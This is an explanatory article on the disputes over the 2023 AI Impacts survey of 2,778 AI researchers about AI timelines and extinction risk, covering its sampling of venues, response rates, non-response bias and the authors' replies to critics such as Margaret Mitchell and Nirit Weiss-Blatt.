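# Criticisms of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", and its authors' replies

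## The survey and the dispute about it

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks AI researchers how soon machines will outdo human workers and whether that will be good or bad for humanity. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, has led four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition ran from 5 to 24 October, and 2,778 researchers took part. At least half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent or more. In January 2024 headline writers reported this as a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

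Critics have objected to almost every step of the survey, from the list of invitees to how the team announced the results. Grace and her co-authors have replied in the press, on forums, in a journal article and in a long FAQ. Some objections are serious, others rest on a misreading of how the team distributed its questions, and a few concern an older edition of the survey. Readers need some knowledge of the survey's design to tell them apart.

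### Who ran the survey and whom they asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the survey. It was published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in October 2025. Five of the nine authors give AI Impacts as their affiliation and two call themselves independent. Julia Fabienne Sandkühler is in the University of Bonn's psychology department, and Jan Brauner is in Oxford's computer science department. Bonn's ethics committee approved the project, and the team preregistered it by publicly filing their analysis plan in advance.

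The team wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining people, 15 percent answered at least one question. A pilot group of 2,006 people got a first notice on 5 October and an invitation on 11 October. Everyone else got the notice on 10 October and the invitation on 15 October, and had nine days to respond.

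The team kept almost all of the questionnaire from earlier editions so that changes in the answers would be more likely to reflect changes in opinion. Of the 39 questions about when AI could do a particular task, 32 were identical to those in 2022. The main difference was in who was invited. The team had approached authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and the move to six venues helped raise the number of respondents from 738 in 2022 to 2,778. The team also added some questions, including a new version of the extinction question with a 100-year time limit.

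In the fourteen months between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and several governments began to work on regulation.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

The survey has two terms for the point at which machines overtake people. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

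Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. It is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Hospitals might still employ surgeons after FAOL, because FAOL requires only that such machines could be built.

The combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, compared with 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 edition. The team asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a rising curve to the three points, and averaged everybody's curves. Someone who gives HLMI a 30 percent chance by 2047 also counts toward the average, so the 2047 date doesn't necessarily mean that half of the respondents expect HLMI by then.

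The two definitions seem to describe nearly the same event, but the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they do not know what accounts for it.

### How the questions were shared out

The full questionnaire was too long for busy researchers, who spend about a quarter of an hour on the survey. The team therefore put most questions to a random fraction of the respondents, between 5 and 50 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote.

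*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes a survey that assigned questions to respondents at random. For questions about dates, half of the sample saw fixed years and gave probabilities, while the other half saw fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave years. Each respondent kept the same format throughout. For example, a respondent assigned fixed years might be asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than full automation of labor (FAOL). She would then estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. She would also be asked about four of the 39 tasks, perhaps including folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay.

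All respondents answered the question about long-run impact. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, they got one of three extinction questions, chosen at random, which differed slightly in wording. The team analysed answers from 655 people to the version with a time limit.

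Of the 2,778 respondents, 95 percent answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and 97 percent answered the long-run impact question. One version of the extinction question has only 655 answers because nearly all the other respondents saw one of the other two versions, which 1,321 and 661 people answered. The low count therefore does not mean that three quarters of the respondents refused to answer.

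The 655 can stand for the whole sample because they were picked at random. Their opinions, seniority and field did not affect which version they saw, so they differ from the other respondents only by chance. By the usual formula, a percentage based on 655 answers has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, compared with about 2 points for 2,778 answers. The smaller group makes the result less precise but does not bias it upward or downward. Random assignment does not correct for non-response, and the 2,778 people who answered may think differently from the invitees who did not.

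### The disputed numbers

The dispute centres on four results about very bad outcomes. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares in the last column come from the journal article.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run impact (e.g. human extinction) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
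| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent, because the single high answer raises the mean but not the median. The survey answers were lopsided in much the same way. Even on the long-run impact question, which has the lowest mean of the four, one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more.

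The 5 percent figure is the middle of a wide range of opinion. Most respondents (68 percent) thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

On the long-run impact question, the median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But despite a year of public alarm about AI, the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

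### How the dispute unfolded

The argument started before the 2023 survey. In spring 2023, several public figures cited the 2022 edition as proof that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, did so in a talk called "The AI Dilemma", and the physicist Max Tegmark in Time.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, replied in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She has studied how effective altruists, members of a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources, draw attention to AI risk. She announced the article on 26 April in a post on her blog, *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023). A second rebuttal, Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), is dated 9 May.

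AI Impacts announced the results of the 2023 survey on 4 January 2024 in social media posts, which the news site DailyAI embedded in its report, and published the preprint the same month. It also announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where at least one reader doubted the value of a survey with such a low response rate. Émile Torres, then a postdoctoral researcher at an ethics centre of Case Western Reserve University, commented on the findings in New Scientist. The university published its own notice, *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in on superhuman AI panic*, on 23 January 2024.

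Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the best-known collection of objections, also dates from early 2024. Three of the four critics in it had been invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond. The fourth critic was Weiss-Blatt. Grace defended the survey in the same article.

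After that the exchange slowed and became more technical. In December 2024 AI Impacts published Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report on how to turn the respondents' answers into forecasts of dates. The JAIR article, published in October 2025, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys together and adds a comparison with other surveys and forecasts.

In *FAQ*, published on 31 October 2025, Grace (2025) writes that most criticisms of the method seem to come from basic misunderstandings. She accepts part of the blame because her group's blog post on the 2022 survey was terse. She also lists what she regards as real weaknesses, including uncertainty about which catastrophes the respondents had in mind, and promises the results of the 2024 edition soon. In mid-April 2026 the FAQ was still the newest post on the group's blog.

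### Complaints that belong to the 2022 edition

Some of the numbers that still circulate in this dispute come from the 2022 survey, not the 2023 one. The most common is 162, the number of people who answered the 2022 question about human inability to control AI. Exactly half of them, 81, gave a probability of 10 percent or more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell) pointed this out, and Techdirt used her count to argue that 81 people were being described as "half of all AI researchers". Upcarta gives a response rate of 4 percent, which is 162 divided by the 4,271 people the team invited.

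The 4 percent figure is misleading even for 2022. Grace and colleagues report that over 90 percent of those who saw any given question answered it. If so, at most about 180 people saw this one, and the calculation counts hundreds of respondents who were never asked the question as having refused to answer it. The survey's overall response rate was 17 percent.

The complaint about small numbers has more merit. With 162 answers, the margin of error on a percentage is about 8 points either way, too wide to say with confidence that half of even this group's peers would agree. The 2023 survey largely settled that point, because the team put the same question to a new and larger sample, and 661 people answered. The median was again 10 percent, and the mean was 19.4 percent, compared with 20.5 percent the year before. Grace suggests in the FAQ that critics who call the survey small may be thinking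 only of the 2022 edition.

Dropout was also a bigger problem in 2022, when 73 percent of respondents finished the questionnaire, compared with 95 percent in 2023. Weiss-Blatt was right when she objected in April 2023 that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey. JAIR had published the very similar 2016 edition in 2018, but the 2022 results did not appear in a journal until the October 2025 article.

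## Which researchers were invited

To decide whom to invite, the survey team counted as an AI researcher anyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues. Statisticians call the resulting list a sampling frame. People outside the frame cannot affect the result, however many of those inside it reply.

### How the team built the list

Three of the six venues are machine-learning conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Two are broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The sixth is the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the venues' 2022 publications. They found email addresses for 92 percent of them by searching those papers, other AI papers and other sources.

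The survey team invited researchers for publishing at these venues that year, regardless of seniority, employer or subject. A doctoral student with one co-authored paper got the same invitation as the head of a laboratory, while a famous researcher who had published nothing there that year was not invited.

In 2022, the team invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, because it was splitting the addresses equally with another survey. In 2023, it invited all of them and added four more venues. About 58 percent of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, or roughly 1,600, had published at NeurIPS or ICML, so the sample would have more than doubled even without the new venues.

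In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says the team chose the venues for their standing. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and researchers widely regard NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the best. AAAI and IJCAI rank slightly lower ("tier 1.5") but cover more kinds of AI, and JMLR is the leading journal. She also argues that writing to every author the team can reach is more transparent than picking experts by judgement or letting a survey spread by word of mouth.

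A team that picks experts one by one can easily end up with people who agree with it. Inviting researchers based on where they had published has a real advantage, because anyone can check the selection against the published proceedings. But the survey team still chose the venues, and Margaret Mitchell objected to that choice.

### The missing ethics conferences

Mitchell told Scientific American that the survey still left out the conferences that deal explicitly with AI and ethics. She named the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), run jointly by the ACM and AAAI. She considers these the top venues in their own field.

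People who publish at these conferences study how AI systems affect the people subject to them. Papers at FAccT in 2022 covered topics including predictive policing, tax audits and job centres. It seems odd for a survey that asks whether AI will be good or bad for humanity to leave out the conferences that specialise in AI's harms. The sampling frame covered some of these researchers, including Mitchell, but only those who had also published at one of the six venues.

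The team replies that it had already broadened the range of researchers it invited. This answers the complaint about small numbers better than it answers Mitchell's criticism, because Grace's reasons for choosing the six venues all concern their rank in machine learning and AI research. Choosing venues that way could exclude a leading conference on AI's social effects.

### What the comparison between venues can show

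Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues had changed the answers. They compared 1,895 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, including some who opened the survey but answered nothing, with 1,375 who had not published at either. For each of 38 milestones, they worked out the year in which each group saw a 50 percent chance of success and took the difference.

The two groups' forecasts differed by about 0.25 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 6.3 years for full automation of labor (FAOL). The FAOL gap is small relative to the forecast, which lay 93 years ahead. The other large gaps were 4.5 years for playing all Atari games and 1.3 years for telephone banking. The groups were less than seven months apart on the remaining 34 milestones. Grace and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences and do not state which group expected the later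 dates.

The comparison is good evidence that the new venues did not cause the HLMI forecast to move 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The groups' forecasts differed by only a quarter of a year, which is far too small to explain that shift.

It is much less helpful on extinction, because it covers only dates. Grace notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the wider pool gave similar answers on existential risk. The medians were similar, but the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes was lower in the later survey. Without a breakdown of those answers by venue, readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from including new respondents and how much from researchers changing their minds.

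The comparison also cannot answer Mitchell's criticism. All six venues mainly publish technical work, and 529 people had published at both an old venue and a new one, so NeurIPS and AAAI authors are unlikely to disagree much. A legal scholar who publishes at FAccT might have quite different views, but the team has no data on that.

### How far ethics researchers could have moved the result

A rough calculation can put an upper limit on how far this could have skewed the results. The 2022 FAccT proceedings (ACM, 2022) contain 181 papers by about 660 authors. *AIES 2022*, a contents page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 77 contributed papers by about 270 people. Allowing for overlap, the two conferences had about 900 authors in total.

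If the team had tried to invite all of them, at its usual success rates, it would have gained about 115 respondents. This assumes that it found addresses for 92 percent of them, that 8 percent of the messages failed, and that 15 percent of the remaining people answered.

On the long-run impact question, about 1,563 of 2,704 people (57.8 percent) gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If all 115 newcomers had answered 0 percent, the share would have been 55.4 percent (1,563 of 2,819), and the median would still have been 5 percent.

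| Extra respondents from FAccT and AIES | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| None (the published result) | 57.8% |
| 115, half as likely as the others to give 5% or more | 56.6% |
| 115, all answering 0% | 55.4% |
| About 420, all answering 0% | 50% |
| Everyone with a working address (about 760), all answering 0% | 45% |

The share would have fallen to half only if more than half of the ethics authors with working addresses had replied and all of those replies had been below 5 percent.

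Even 115 zeros is unlikely, because some authors at these conferences would probably have given a higher answer. One of the FAccT papers has 30 authors from the AI company Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another has 23 from Google's DeepMind. At AIES, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented a paper on present-day AI as a potential existential risk factor. Some of the 900 had also already been invited, as Mitchell had, so fewer than 900 would be new.

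The published median for the question about human inability to control AI is more fragile. It was 10 percent, but only 51 percent of the 661 respondents gave 10 percent or more. About 27 of the 115 newcomers would have seen this version of the question. If around 20 of them had answered below 10 percent, the median would have fallen below 10 percent. Chance alone could have moved it just as far, so this shows the fragility of the median more than the effect of including ethics conferences.

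### Whose expertise counts

The calculation weights every author equally, and the six venues have some twenty times as many authors as FAccT and AIES. Equal weighting is right for describing the opinions of people who publish on AI, but less obviously right for learning about the risk. Someone who thought the two fields equally well informed might instead give each field's result equal weight. In the all-zero case, the share giving at least 5 percent would then be 29 percent rather than 55 percent. The example is artificial, but it shows how much the result depends on the weights, which a survey cannot determine.

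Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up these two aims. Grace argues in the FAQ that people have often assumed nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and that this could reassure the public if it were true. A survey of technical researchers can refute that assumption whether or not the worried ones are right. The six venues are a sensible choice for this purpose, and the absence of FAccT hardly matters.

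The answers are weaker evidence about the risk itself. Publishing a paper at ICML shows that researchers can do machine-learning research, but estimating the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity also requires judging how companies compete, how governments react and how institutions fail. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI's course. They also cite earlier work in which subject experts forecast poorly.

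Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he points out in Scientific American that nobody asked them to back up their predictions. He would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about its harms and benefits. She thinks that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever has to decide. She adds that the numbers are rough, and that doing more analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact figures. Her view on that last point is close to Dietterich's.

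Her argument justifies asking AI researchers, but not asking only them. FAccT's authors are fairly well informed too. In 2022, about a third of the conference's accepted papers were in its tracks on law and policy, philosophy, social science, and historical and cultural critique. These tracks cover some of the non-technical factors that Grace and colleagues say their respondents may lack knowledge of. Grace and colleagues recommend combining surveys like theirs with other evidence, including from professional forecasters and experts in other subjects.

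Better-informed people would not necessarily give lower numbers. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median of 9 percent, while those who had thought little about it gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues interpret this kind of pattern cautiously, since people may think hard about a danger because it already worries them.

Their figures for the long-run impact question are also hard to reconcile. In one appendix table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, but in the next table, the median among those who had thought more was 5 percent. Unless the tables define the group differently, one of them must be wrong, and it would be unwise to rely much on either.

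### Who helps to choose the questions

Inviting ethics researchers would have let them answer questions that other people had written. Most of the questions date from 2016. The team tested new ones in interviews with AI researchers and students, and Grace describes asking test respondents to think aloud as they worked through the survey. Thinking aloud is a good way to find out whether people understand a question, but it is not designed to reveal which questions are missing.

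The 2023 questionnaire did cover some of the subjects that FAccT authors study. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, including biased AI systems that make injustice worse and AI that widens economic inequality. It did not ask how likely the scenarios were. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents who gave a scenario a high concern rating thought it probable or disastrous. The survey therefore produced an easily quoted percentage for extinction but no comparable figure for discrimination.

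The team did test the effect of mentioning an ethics topic in one question, which asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave some examples. Half of the respondents saw an extra example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. This is mildly reassuring, though adding an example is a much smaller change than adding a new set of questions.

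At least one contributor to the survey's design has also published at an AI ethics conference. Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 edition, had a paper at AIES in 2022 on whether the threat of automation changes people's policy preferences.

A fuller response to Mitchell would be to invite FAccT and AIES authors and also ask some of them to help draft the questionnaire. But respondents already see only a fraction of the questions, so each new question would mean fewer answers to the others or a longer survey. If the old questions were rewritten, their results could no longer be compared with those from earlier years.

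## Who answered and who did not

The survey team could reach 18,459 researchers by email, and 15,681 of them did not answer any questions. If these researchers think differently about AI from the 2,778 who did answer, the published medians describe a self-selected group rather than the field. Some critics have gone further and wrongly argued that only 3 or 4 percent of the people invited answered the questions about extinction.

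### Where the 3 and 4 percent figures come from

Both figures come from the 2022 edition. Mathias Sundin, who wrote the article on Upcarta, got 4 percent by counting people who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. The other extinction question that year received 149 answers, which gives 3.5 percent by the same method.

Sundin also calculated that 22 percent of the 738 people who took the survey had answered, and called that low too, which is the same mistake on a smaller scale. Grace (2022) did mention when she published the results that different people got the two extinction questions, but only in passing, as a possible reason the medians differed, so a reader could easily miss it.

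The same mistake is just as easy to make with the 2023 numbers. The version of the extinction question with a 100-year limit got 655 answers, or 3.5 percent of the working addresses. The three versions together got 2,637, or 14.3 percent. The counts that Grace and colleagues published show at which stage the team lost people.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 | 100% |
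| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Answered the long-run impact question | 2,704 | 14.6% |
| Reached the last question | 2,650 | 14.4% |
| Answered one of the extinction questions | 2,637 | 14.3% |

About 82 percent of the people with working addresses never opened the survey, by far the largest loss of potential respondents at any stage. Its questions cannot have put these people off unless they had read them elsewhere.

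### Skipped questions and drop-out

Nearly everyone who started the survey continued with it. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic questions, free-text questions and questions that depended on an earlier answer. The most frequently skipped question was how many years it will take to fully automate the job of AI researcher, which 90 percent answered.

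In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace works out how far missing answers could have skewed the results on the long-run impact question. In the worst case, the 5 percent who dropped out were the 5 percent least worried about AI. If 100 respondents were lined up from least to most worried, the median would fall between the 50th and the 51st. Without the first five, that point falls between the 45th and 46th of the remaining 95, so the median of all 100 would be at roughly the 47.5th percentile of the answers the team received.

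For the extinction questions, which came later, Grace also assumes that the least worried 5 percent of those who reached the end skipped the question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers. In both cases, she reports, the answer at that point is still 5 percent. She concedes more to her critics than she needed to, because the 2,637 answers came from 95 percent of all respondents. Drop-out and skipping together therefore removed about 5 percent of the answers, not the 10 percent she assumes.

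The same reasoning is much weaker for the 2022 edition, because more than a quarter of the respondents did not finish. In the worst case, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile.

The 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything are a bigger worry than the drop-outs. Respondents could skip every question except the one on long-run impact, which gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. Anyone who disliked that question had to answer it or leave. Grace points out that the 492 could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and that only the third page mentions extinction. She thinks many of them left before reaching that page.

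If all 492 people who left the survey had stayed and given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, the share of respondents giving at least 5 percent would have fallen from 57.8 to 48.9 percent, and the median would have dropped below 5 percent. If only half had done so, the share would have been 53 percent. The real effect is probably smaller still, since people abandon online surveys for many reasons unrelated to their views.

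Grace also argues that if many researchers had declined the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more of those who started it would have quit when they reached those questions. This is reasonable, but the team paid participants, so people who disliked the questions had a reason to finish anyway.

### Is 15 percent too low?

Grace announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), where a commenter called lilly objected to the response rate. Lilly argued that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. According to lilly, medical journals are much stricter, with JAMA asking for response rates above 60 percent and the BMJ for more than 65 percent.

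Such rules reflect how much non-respondents could change a result. If 40 percent of respondents hold some view and the response rate is 60 percent, the true share among everyone invited must lie between 24 percent (if no non-respondent holds the view) and 64 percent (if they all do). With a response rate of 15 percent, the range is 6 to 91 percent. The response rate by itself therefore rules out very little, and the case for the survey has to rest on other evidence about the people who did not respond.

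Grace and colleagues reply that 15 percent is normal for a survey of this kind. They cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26 percent and an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Among other surveys of AI researchers, one from 2019 got answers from 524 of 2,652 authors at two of the same conferences (20 percent), and one from 2022 got answers from 327 of the 6,323 computational linguists in its target population (5 percent). In the FAQ, Grace compares the response rate with that of a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 4 percent.

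lilly had already rejected this defence. Few large surveys pay their respondents so well, which makes 15 percent look worse, and many expert surveys may simply not be very useful. On the logic, lilly is right. The comparison suggests that the team recruited about as well as anyone does, but a normal response rate can still produce an unrepresentative sample.

lilly also complained that the preprint did not give the response rate until about page 20. The abstract of the journal version still leaves it out, and readers learn there only that most groups responded at similar rates.

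Grace asked lilly where the idea that researchers are unconcerned came from, and why that source should be less biased than the survey. lilly had got it from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom was sympathetic to worries about AI risk but did not think the survey's results matched what colleagues said. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the discussion, found the results broadly in line with the academic opinion he had encountered. Both impressions are weak evidence compared with 2,778 answers, but they show why people who see the same response rate can trust the survey to different degrees.

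### How the team tried to limit bias

The team's main precaution was to keep the invitation vague. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people could not easily decide based on their opinions whether to take the survey.

As a second precaution, the team offered to pay participants. In the pilot, it offered about a thousand people $50, or the same amount for charity, and offered another thousand nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 works out to a good hourly wage even for a well-paid researcher. Christiano argued that payment leaves less room for bias from opinions, because people who take part for the money are not motivated by their views on AI. He added that it may attract more academics and junior employees.

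The team also announced the survey in advance, discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back, and sent at least four reminders.

The emails were not entirely vague, since they named members of the team and their institutions and linked to earlier editions, which had attracted a lot of press by October 2023. Grace replies in the FAQ that the linked pages do not give extinction much prominence, and the abstract of the 2016 paper does not mention it. She also points out that hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts at the time of the 2016 edition, yet its response rate was somewhat higher and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was the same 5 percent. If the group's growing fame had drawn in worried researchers, that median should have gone up. This is decent evidence, although researchers in general could have become less worried over the same period, which would have hidden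 the effect.

Some people decline because of their opinions, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading the questions. In the 2024 edition, the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they did not want to take part, but only twelve people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they did not want to help campaigns to slow AI progress, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace takes this as a hint that people with such objections could make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though she doubts it and expects the effect to be small even then.

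Her expectation holds if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Ten percent of the non-respondents in 2023 is 1,568 people. If all of them would have answered below 5 percent on the long-run impact question, the share giving at least 5 percent would fall from 57.8 to about 53 percent. If the proportion were instead two in twelve, as in the actual replies, the share would fall to just under 50 percent. Twelve replies are far too few to choose between the two proportions.

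### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

The team could not ask non-respondents for their opinions, but it could find public information about them. It drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used such information to make its best guess at each person's gender, region, year of starting a PhD, number of citations and type of employer.

People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. The phrase "similar rates" in the journal abstract understates these gaps.

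Correcting the underrepresentation of industry researchers and women among respondents would not have moved the medians much. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5 percent in both industry and academia, so adding more people from industry should make little difference. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about one in ten of the people invited. Even if no woman had put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 percent or more, restoring women to their proportion of those invited would lower the share of respondents who did by only about 2 percentage points.

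Respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia gave a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for those from North America and Europe. Asia was under-represented, so a more balanced sample might have been slightly more worried, which weakens the critics' case. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, asked the team to give more weight to under-represented groups, though he too expected most of the effects to be small.

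This evidence is reassuring about response bias by gender, region and employer, but much weaker on bias by opinion. Two researchers of the same age in the same department can disagree completely about AI risk, and public records would not show which of them was more likely to reply.

### Were the respondents too junior?

Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally does not answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She told Scientific American that surveys like this probably attract people who get less email or are keen to have their voices heard, "so more junior people". She seems to be right, judging by the figure for highly cited authors. Grace and colleagues checked whether this affects the results by comparing how more and less senior respondents answered the question about long-run impact.

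| Group | Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

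The survey's authors conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair when seniority is measured by citations. Respondents with at least 1,000 citations were slightly more worried than respondents as a whole, so more replies from such researchers would, if anything, have slightly raised the share who were worried.

The last three rows fit the conclusion less well. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance falls steadily with experience. It is 48 percent among people with at least 20 years in their field, which puts that group's median below 5 percent. Grace and colleagues do not give the sizes of these groups, so the drop could be partly chance. If the drop is real, it gives Mitchell's point some support, but the effect on the survey's result would be limited, since the share would still have been 48 percent if only these veterans had answered.

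### How much selection it would take

Christiano asked lilly to estimate the size of the suspected bias and offered a figure himself. If researchers who are worried about AI were three times as likely to respond as those who are not, the roughly 40 percent of respondents who gave extinction or something similar at least a 10 percent chance would correspond to only about 20 percent of all researchers.

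A short formula makes it possible to check this and to try other numbers. Let p be the true share of researchers who hold a view, and suppose that people who hold it are k times as likely to respond as people who do not. If the others respond at a rate r, respondents with the view make up kr × p of everyone invited, and respondents without it make up r × (1 − p). The share s that the survey observes is then

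s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for the true share gives

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s = 40 percent and k = 3, p is 18 percent, close to Christiano's rough figure. The table below also applies the formula to the 57.8 percent of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

| k | True share if 40% of respondents hold the view | True share if 57.8% do |
|---|---|---|
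| 0.67 (holders less likely to respond) | 50% | 67% |
| 1 (no selection) | 40% | 57.8% |
| 1.37 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 31% |

Christiano thought it implausible that views on AI risk could triple someone's chance of responding, and he would have found even a doubling surprising. The invitation did not mention risk, so he saw no obvious way for those views to matter so much. He also cited the "piranha problem", a statistical argument that a single outcome cannot have many large, independent causes. If views on risk could double the chance of responding, other traits presumably could too, and they could not all have effects that big. The largest demographic gaps in the survey were around a factor of 1.5, and he expected an effect of about that size. The 40 percent might then really be 30 or 50 percent, depending on the direction of the bias.

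This estimate is sensible, but it still leaves the survey's best-known result in doubt. A k of only 1.37 would bring the share giving at least 5 percent down to half. That would happen if about 17 percent of the more worried researchers replied and 13 percent of the less worried. Outsiders would not notice this difference, which is smaller than the gaps the team found for industry, women and highly cited authors. A k of about 1.05 would be enough to change the fragile 10 percent median on human inability to control AI.

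Even if correcting for selection moved the median below 5 percent, many researchers would still give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The share would be 48 percent at k = 1.5 and nearly a third at k = 3, a value Christiano found hard to believe. Selection could easily explain the difference between "nearly half" and "half of AI researchers", but it would have to be enormous for the true share to be a small fringe.

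Christiano also noted that non-response is less of a problem for comparisons, such as which risks researchers take more seriously or how their views change over time. If worried researchers are always somewhat more likely to reply, the bias affects each edition of the survey in much the same way.

### Respondents who had barely thought about the subject

Grace's best reply to the charge of selection bias is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5 percent to the extinction questions, the same as respondents overall. The survey asked people how much they had thought about these impacts, with five options from "very little" to "a great deal". This group chose one of the two lowest options, which came with the examples "I can't remember thinking about this" and "It has come up in conversation a few times".

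People who have hardly thought about a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because they feel strongly about it. They are also unlikely to have known about earlier editions or recognised Grace's name. If AI safety enthusiasts had been overrepresented and had raised the median, removing them should lower it, but it does not.

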